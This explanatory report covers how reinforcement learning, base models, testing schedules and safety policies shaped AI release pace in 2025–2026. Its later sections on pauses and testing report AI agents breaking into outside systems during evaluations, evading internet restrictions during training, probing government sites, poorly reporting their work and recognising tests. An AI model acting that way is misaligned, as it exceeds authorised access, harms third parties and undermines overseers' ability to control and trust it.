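The Gemma result is from *PrismaCoder* (2026), where the model scored 46.6 as released. Worked examples added 9 points and RL added another 9. For Python graphics, worked examples added 3.9 points and RL added 1.7. Other models did the judging, and the result can depend on which one is used. GPT-4.1 rated the model higher after RL on how well its HTML graphics did the assigned task, while the newer GPT-5.5 rated it higher before RL.

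### Better training or longer reasoning?

An RL-trained model may score higher because it reasons better or because it reasons for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord separated the two effects for an early reasoning model in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. With the length of reasoning held fixed, RL gave a notable boost. RL also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which raised its scores much more.

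Both effects depend on the training, because the base model couldn't have used the extra tokens as effectively. But a developer pays for the training once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

DeepSeek's experiment shows a close link between reinforcement learning and answer length. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although nobody instructed the model to write more. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Having the trained model answer each AIME question repeatedly and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training.

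RL can also teach a model to finish a task in fewer steps. In *KARL*, the typical search on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 50 steps to 20 after one round of training. The final model scored 6 points higher across six tasks than the model it started from and cost less per query, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate how much of the 2024 acceleration came from RL and how much from longer reasoning. Developers expanded both within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated by date.

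### What is known about OpenAI's models

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. o3 scored 146.8 on the ECI, up from 142.3 for o1. A chart from OpenAI's launch video shows that o3's RL used about ten times as much compute as o1's. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original o1 charts, so the absolute amounts are unknown. The o3 chart also doesn't establish that the two models had the same base or differed only in RL.

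*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a similar increase in RL compute between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch scores Grok 3 at 138.7 and Grok 4 at 147.4. This fits the idea that RL produced much of the gain, but again, other differences between the models could have contributed.

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered without extended reasoning. It scored 137.2, about 5 points below o1, which was released two months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150 that August, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

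That estimate is an inference from outside OpenAI. If it is right, more training compute can't explain the 12.8-point difference. RL is the obvious candidate for much of it, but GPT-5 got its score in a setting with extensive reasoning, and better data and pre-training methods could also have helped.

### RL gains flatten out

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

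The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1.

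| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 12 points |
| 4,000 | 52% | 12 points |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 points |
| 64,000 | 59.4% | 1.8 points |

A developer can use the curve to predict whether a run is worth continuing. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the results out to 100,000. On a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results at 45,000.

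The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer that relies on short runs may choose a worse method.

The larger model also had a much higher ceiling. It overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

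Each curve applies to one model and one set of training tasks. A developer who adds new tasks or changes the base model starts a new curve, so one curve flattening doesn't mean that all RL progress is ending. Khatri and colleagues mainly measured performance on problems similar to those in the training set, where gains are easiest to obtain.

### Ord's case that cheap RL gains are ending

Ord argues that developers got large gains from RL mainly because they started from almost nothing. His earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), explains why he expects RL to be an inefficient way to learn. A model in RL may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score, whereas in pre-training it can learn from every token.

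A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average amount is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, but about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training does for the same compute.

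His second argument relies on OpenAI's charts. For o1, 100 times as much compute at the time of use raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart looks similar, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Ord estimates, more roughly, that a similar gain would take 1,000 times as much compute at the time of use or a million times as much compute for RL.

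Even with such poor returns, scaling up RL can be very worthwhile while it uses a small part of the total compute. The next table sets pre-training compute at 1 and shows how the total changes with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |

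An xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached the point where RL and pre-training used equal amounts of compute. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close to that point. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his preprint of the same argument, says that most further gains from this approach would then require models to reason at much greater length.

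The information argument does not by itself explain why RL's slope is shallower. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues. Longer answers could have that effect, because each score then takes more compute to obtain.

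The slopes come mostly from one developer's results on one kind of mathematics test. Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that a better method can change both the efficiency and the performance ceiling, so Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 isn't a fixed property of RL. Their curve also supports part of Ord's argument, since returns shrink as a model approaches its ceiling.

OpenAI's progress hasn't slowed noticeably since Ord wrote. Its flagships gained 14 to 15 ECI points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. That counts against any prediction of an early halt, but he had allowed for another jump. Without OpenAI's RL figures, outsiders can't check how much of the progress came from RL.

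### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

RL rewards answers that the model has already produced, so it may only make the model's best existing behaviour more common. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

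Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has made the model four times as good when it gives a single answer, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

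In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

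Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in an arithmetic benchmark, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, so RL had apparently not introduced new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

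*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B. RL improved single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence, because it would be only one problem on a 30-problem test.

Other experiments have found gains at every number of attempts tested. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 16,000 GPU-hours, reported that the model used solution strategies its base model could not, according to Khatri and colleagues. In *KARL*, the trained model did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. But the starting model might still overtake the trained one with more than 16 attempts, since Yue and colleagues often needed many more to see this happen.

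Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a stronger test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pre-trained a small model on an invented language in which fixed rules replace a string of symbols with a single symbol. The model then had to reduce long strings to one target symbol within 256 tokens. Because they knew all the rules and all the pre-training data, they could check every step.

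The pre-trained model failed all 32 of the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, and the pre-training data contained no steps of this kind. The share of combined steps began to rise after about 5,000 rounds of training, and they became the most common kind after about 12,500, so a short run would not have shown the change.

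The hardest problems were hard because a step-by-step solution didn't fit into 256 tokens. RL therefore taught the model a shortcut for something it could already do slowly, but the model needed that shortcut to succeed within the limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do, which would reconcile these findings. If the model sometimes solves a whole problem, RL makes success more common. If it can do each part but rarely puts them together, RL may teach the combination, provided that at least a few attempts succeed. If it can't do the parts, it needs other training first. Qu's tests on three small models support the requirement that some attempts succeed. RL failed when the models never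 produced a complete solution, even though they had mastered every part. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get RL started.

The effect of RL can also depend on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL directly to unfinished base models improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on a mathematics benchmark. When the models were first trained on worked examples, RL mainly made them more consistent.

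Greater consistency can matter a great deal on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. RL could therefore make much longer tasks feasible without teaching the model any new skill.

### The base model still matters

RL's share of a gain depends partly on which improvement is counted first. In this hypothetical example, a developer improves both its base model and its RL:

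| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 10% | 40% |
| New base model | 20% | 70% |

The total gain is 60 points. If we count RL first, RL adds 30 points and the new base model adds the other 30. If we count the base model first, it adds 10 and RL adds 50. Both orders are valid, so RL's share is either 50% or 83%.

In real models, the base model has a large effect on performance. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models identical training on worked examples, and they scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a range of 32.7 points. The public versions, with their developers' own post-training, scored only 7 to 10 points higher, and different test conditions may account for some of that difference.

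A new base model can also do well without any RL of its own. In *No Second Run* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model scored 69% on the same benchmark after light training on worked examples, about the same as the public version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. If the examples came from models trained with RL, though, the new model gained some of the benefit of RL indirectly.

### Which 2026 flagships have a new base model?

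GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the clearest case of a new base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports this in its headline, and AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) repeats it. Both are press reports, and "fully retrained" doesn't specify how much extra pre-training earlier models had.

If the reports are right, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without a fully new base model. GPT-5.4 came out 210 days after GPT-5 and scored 6.5 points higher on the ECI, a rate of about 11 points a year. RL probably accounts for a large part of that gain, alongside other post-training, additional pre-training and longer reasoning.

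The switch to a new base with GPT-5.5 didn't bring an unusually large jump. GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points above GPT-5.4 on Epoch's index, the smallest of the five gains between successive flagships from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra in the September data. Astra's gain of 4 points was the largest. The differences between these gains are well within the margin of error, and the index doesn't measure every benefit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.4 on three evaluations while using fewer tokens.

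It is unclear whether Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 also have new base models, and their version numbers and knowledge cutoffs cannot settle the question. Astra's relatively large gain could come from a new base model or from a longer RL run on GPT-5.5's base model.

The benefit of a new base model may appear only after several rounds of post-training. OpenAI's models gained about 6.5 points in the 133 days from GPT-5.5 to Astra, or 18 points a year, compared with 11 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. An error of 2 or 3 points in either gain could remove most of that difference.

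## What limits how soon one version can follow another?

To release a new version, a developer has to write code and prepare RL tasks, train the model, test it, and decide who gets access first. AI coding tools mainly speed up the coding and task preparation. The other steps depend on how long the model's tasks take, how many chips are available, and how fast testers can work.

### A 60-day cycle with faster coding

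Suppose a developer spends 20 days on coding and task-building, 25 on RL and 15 on testing, one after the other. If new tools make coding and task-building three times as fast, that stage takes 6.7 days instead of 20. The full cycle shortens by about 22%, from 60 days to 46.7.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the new duration as a fraction of the old one is

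(1 − p) + p ÷ s.

Here p is 1/3 and s is 3, which gives 0.78.

| Change | Coding and tasks | RL | Testing | Cycle | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 25 days | 15 days | 60 days | – |
| Coding and tasks three times as fast | 6.7 | 25 | 15 | 46.7 | 22% |
| Coding and tasks take no time | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 33% |
| Coding and tasks three times as fast, testing cut to 5 days | 6.7 | 25 | 5 | 36.7 | 39% |

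Faster coding also makes it more tempting to test less, because cutting ten days of testing would shorten the original cycle by 17% but the 46.7-day cycle by 21%.

A developer can prepare the next version's code and tasks while the current version is in training. Each new version then takes only the 40 days of RL and testing, so faster coding would save no time.

### Tasks and rollouts

AI can write RL tasks quickly, but someone still has to check that each task is solvable and that the model can't cheat the task's scorer. Some faults appear only during training, as Cursor found with Composer's invalid commands.

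Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. A developer has to check this by trying them on the latest version, so it can't finish preparing the tasks before that version exists.

Long tasks slow down the training itself. If a model has to compile a large program and run its tests, faster chips help it write text sooner, but it still has to wait for the compilation and tests to finish. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because of such delays.

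Suppose each rollout lasts four hours and a run needs 200 updates. If every update has to wait for a new batch of rollouts, the run takes at least 800 hours, or 33 days. Extra chips let the developer generate more rollouts at once, which makes each update more reliable, but each rollout still takes four hours.

Asynchronous training can shorten the run. If the developer starts a new batch every hour, four batches are in progress at any time and one finishes each hour. The run then takes about eight and a half days. The drawback is that the weights change three times between the start of a batch and its use in an update.

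As models improve, developers replace short tasks with longer ones, so this part of the cycle could take longer even with better software.

### More chips allow more versions at once

Research experiments, large training runs, safety tests and paying customers all need computing power, so a team may have to wait its turn. Developers buy capacity years ahead, but those contracts don't help a team that needs more machines this week. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel.

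When more chips arrive, a developer can run several cycles in parallel. Three 60-day cycles that start 20 days apart produce a version every 20 days, though each version still takes 60 days to make.

The developer would not learn from its finished models any faster. Version 1 is ready on day 60, but work on versions 2 and 3 began on days 20 and 40. Version 4, which starts on day 60, is the first that can build on the finished version 1 and its test results. Teams can share tasks and early findings before then, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

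Testing can become the next bottleneck. Suppose one team tests versions one at a time and spends 15 days on each. It can keep up with a new version every 20 days. But if the developer runs five cycles in parallel, a version arrives every 12 days, and each one waits three days longer than the one before. The developer then has to hire more testers, test less or release less often.

### How long testing takes

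OpenAI's testing periods had become much shorter by 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate the company's newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

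OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This plausibly explains faster testing with fixed questions, which software can run and score quickly. It is less convincing for the search for unknown problems, where experts have to try things and follow up on what they find. If that search sometimes needs two months, it can take almost as long as the average of 68 days between OpenAI's flagship releases in 2026.

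There are also many things to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 70 pages on topics such as health advice, hallucinations, deception and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules before it covers the most dangerous capabilities. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next version, has separate sets of tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

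The clearest schedule for outside testing comes from SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated configurations | 11 |
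| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

SecureBio tested one early variant without OpenAI's biological classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. The variant rarely refused to help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

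The testing therefore led to a change, and SecureBio had a week with the updated configurations before its final report. Its 22 days were more than some o3 testers had, but far fewer than GPT-4's testers had. One group's schedule in one field isn't enough to show whether testing at OpenAI has generally become longer again. SecureBio's work also didn't necessarily delay the release by 22 days, because OpenAI could continue its own tests during that time.

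OpenAI's own testers also found problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules) declined. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, the same number of days of testing produces less reliable results, and testers may need more realistic tests that take longer to build.

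Staged access can add time after testing, but a developer can skip it. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with a limited set of organisations and promising access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became available to paying ChatGPT users and through the API on the same day. Google took longer with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. In late October, thezvi described the model as still in its evaluation period.

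### How old the tested model is when results appear

OpenAI had SecureBio's findings before the launch, but the public summary came out 15 days after it. Academic research usually takes much longer. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examines 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and counts the days from the release of the newest model each one tested to the study's publication.

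| Type of publication | Number | Median age of newest tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

At its average pace in 2026, OpenAI would release about four new flagships in 281 days. A typical preprint would appear before the next flagship, but in three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, yet the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

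In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a successor in the same family. Only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Seven identified a model precisely enough to establish which version they used, which matters because developers can change a model without changing its name.

Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover many subjects, including medicine, education and programming. They aren't a random sample or mainly safety tests, so the exact ages may not apply to safety research. Still, safety researchers who publish in journals face the same delays from peer review.

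An old result can still be correct. Iacono points out that a finding about how much students trust AI may remain useful for years, while a finding that models can't do a certain task can become outdated with the next release. He gives the example of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which were released 77 days apart. OpenAI reported gains of 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 11 points on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, though some of the difference may come from changes in how OpenAI ran the tests. Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous can become outdated this quickly, because it is also a finding about what a model can't do.

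### When does a changed model need a new assessment?

Developers also need a rule for when to repeat a full risk assessment. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Either of two conditions called for a new assessment:

- The model had at least four times as much effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in training methods.
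- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared this text with version 3.0 of the policy and found that both conditions were gone. In their place, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's announcement gave the new schedule but did not mention that the company had dropped the fourfold trigger.

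If progress sped up, the old rule would require assessments more often, while the new schedule would stay the same. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes 7.2 months to grow fourfold, so the old rule's six-month condition is met first. If it grows 1,000-fold a year, it quadruples every 2.4 months, and the old rule would require five assessments a year, compared with at least two under the new one.

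Zhu classifies the change as a weakening, which is right if progress is fast. If progress is slower, the two rules could lead to about the same number of assessments. Anthropic also still tests new models before release. But its flagship models came out every 58 days on average in 2026, so three could come out between Risk Reports published six months apart.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, once aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It later replaced this rule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards.

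Zhu also found a provision in OpenAI's safety framework that could make repeated post-training faster. If a model is below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold, versions fine-tuned from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This doesn't help with OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, because it is above that threshold for biology and at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's revision removed another possible source of delay. The old policy required it to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. The new policy commits it to delaying development only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

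Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes, and no one else coded them independently. This makes his overall statistics less reliable but matters less here, because he prints the old and new wording of each rule.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The warning is in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public. It is one of the risks that take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a related warning that there may not be enough time to evaluate new models.

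The New Republic reports that Anthropic also told investors some capabilities may be discovered only after release. It might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at considerable expense. Time saved by testing less could therefore be lost later.

Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone doesn't show that Anthropic's testing has fallen behind. An amended filing from 2 November is more informative because it describes past events. In it, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't identified significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, on the Romanian site Ziare.com. The company may fail to do so again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* gives a similar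 account. A company that notices an acceleration late will also be late in hiring testers and preparing new tests.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, safety incidents forced both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. OpenAI's came first, in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

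OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and resumed it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out six days after that, so the run was almost certainly meant for a later model, and any delay from the hold would not show in Astra's release date.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the pause evidently didn't stop all work on new versions.

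OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September, it had decided to stop other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) traced the decision to an incident five days earlier, in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Because the pause also covered evaluation, OpenAI couldn't use the time to finish testing its models.

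News came on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company did so because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI kept releasing cheaper models during this period, including GPT-6.1 Sol one day after the news about Astra. A pause in training does not immediately affect models that are already finished.

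### Did the next releases slip?

OpenAI planned to release its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended October date.

GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, close to the gaps of 77 and 84 days between OpenAI's flagships earlier in the year, so the release dates alone don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on 15 October, the gaps would have been 42 and 33 days. Shelving a version can therefore roughly double the release interval without delaying the next version.

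It is harder to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra itself was late. SecureBio had access to it by 26 October, about a month after the pause began. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Much of GPT-6.2 Astra's training probably happened before the pause. If so, the lost weeks are more likely to delay a later model.

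The longer wait still brought a sizeable improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The average cost of a task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. Some of the work on the shelved version may have carried over into its replacement, but OpenAI's public descriptions of the two models don't show how closely they are related.

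Anthropic's schedule shows no obvious delay. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1, and the previous gap was 84 days. Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon before GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. Mynavi News reports that by then GPT-6 Astra had fallen behind Fable 5.2 on some programming benchmarks and behind Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index.

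## Is AI assistance shortening the development cycle?

AI coding tools directly shorten only the steps that consist of coding, but their effect could build up over several versions if each model speeds up its developer's work on the next one. This process is the improvement loop. Its speed depends on two numbers, the gain per cycle (g) and the cycle time (T). If every cycle improves the model by the same percentage, capability grows at the rate

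ln(1 + g) ÷ T.

Suppose one developer improves its model by 5% every 60 days and another improves its model by 2.5% every 30 days. The first model's growth rate is ln(1.05) ÷ 60 = 0.00081 a day, and the second's is ln(1.025) ÷ 30 = 0.00082. Over a year, the first model improves by 34.6% and the second by 35.0%, even though the second developer finishes twice as many versions.

AI assistance can affect either number. Faster coding may reduce T, while running more experiments in the same time may raise g.

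### When each cycle is shorter than the last

Suppose the first cycle takes 60 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. The cycles take 60, 54, 48.6 days and so on. However many there are, they all fit into

60 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 600 days.

With a fixed gain of 5% per cycle, the model would improve without limit in under 20 months. That can't happen in practice, so the cycles would eventually have to stop shrinking.

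One reason is that some work takes a fixed amount of time. In the earlier example of a 60-day cycle, RL and testing took 40 days. If those 40 days can't shrink and the other 20 fall by 10% with each cycle, the total approaches 40 days.

| Cycle | Length if everything shrinks | Total time so far | Length if 40 days are fixed | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
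| 5th | 39 | 246 | 53 | 282 |
| 10th | 23 | 391 | 48 | 530 |
| 20th | 8 | 527 | 43 | 976 |
| 40th | 1 | 591 | 40 | 1,797 |

With 40 fixed days and a gain of 5% per cycle, the loop raises annual growth from 35% to 56%, and growth then stays at that rate.

A loop can also fade because the feedback is weak. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, the better model that results adds another 5%, and the one after that adds 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, they never total more than 20%. For the loop to sustain itself, each speed-up has to lead to another that is at least as large.

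### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

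Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed what the eightfold increase in code implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In part of his argument, he supposes that engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that each research result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that engineers now write more code per result, or that AI also speeds up their other work.

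AI assistance is probably both shortening the development cycle and adding work that wouldn't otherwise be done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of API error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it added a lot of code without necessarily bringing the next model closer. The company also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which has made review a new bottleneck.

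Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

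Deciding what to try next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction, and had models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

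Anthropic's broadest measure is an index it published in September 2026. It divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each kind Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though none of the work was fully automated. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, gives the monthly figures from March to July as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14% and 22%.

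Claude models also made the ratings. When Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, the two agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore not obviously biased, but the levels are hard to apply consistently, and the index describes the company that built it.

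Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of the total time and now took none, the whole process would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from tasks on which people and Claude work together, which is possible because AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work by August. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, argues that progress could accelerate enormously before full automation, for example if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

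### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

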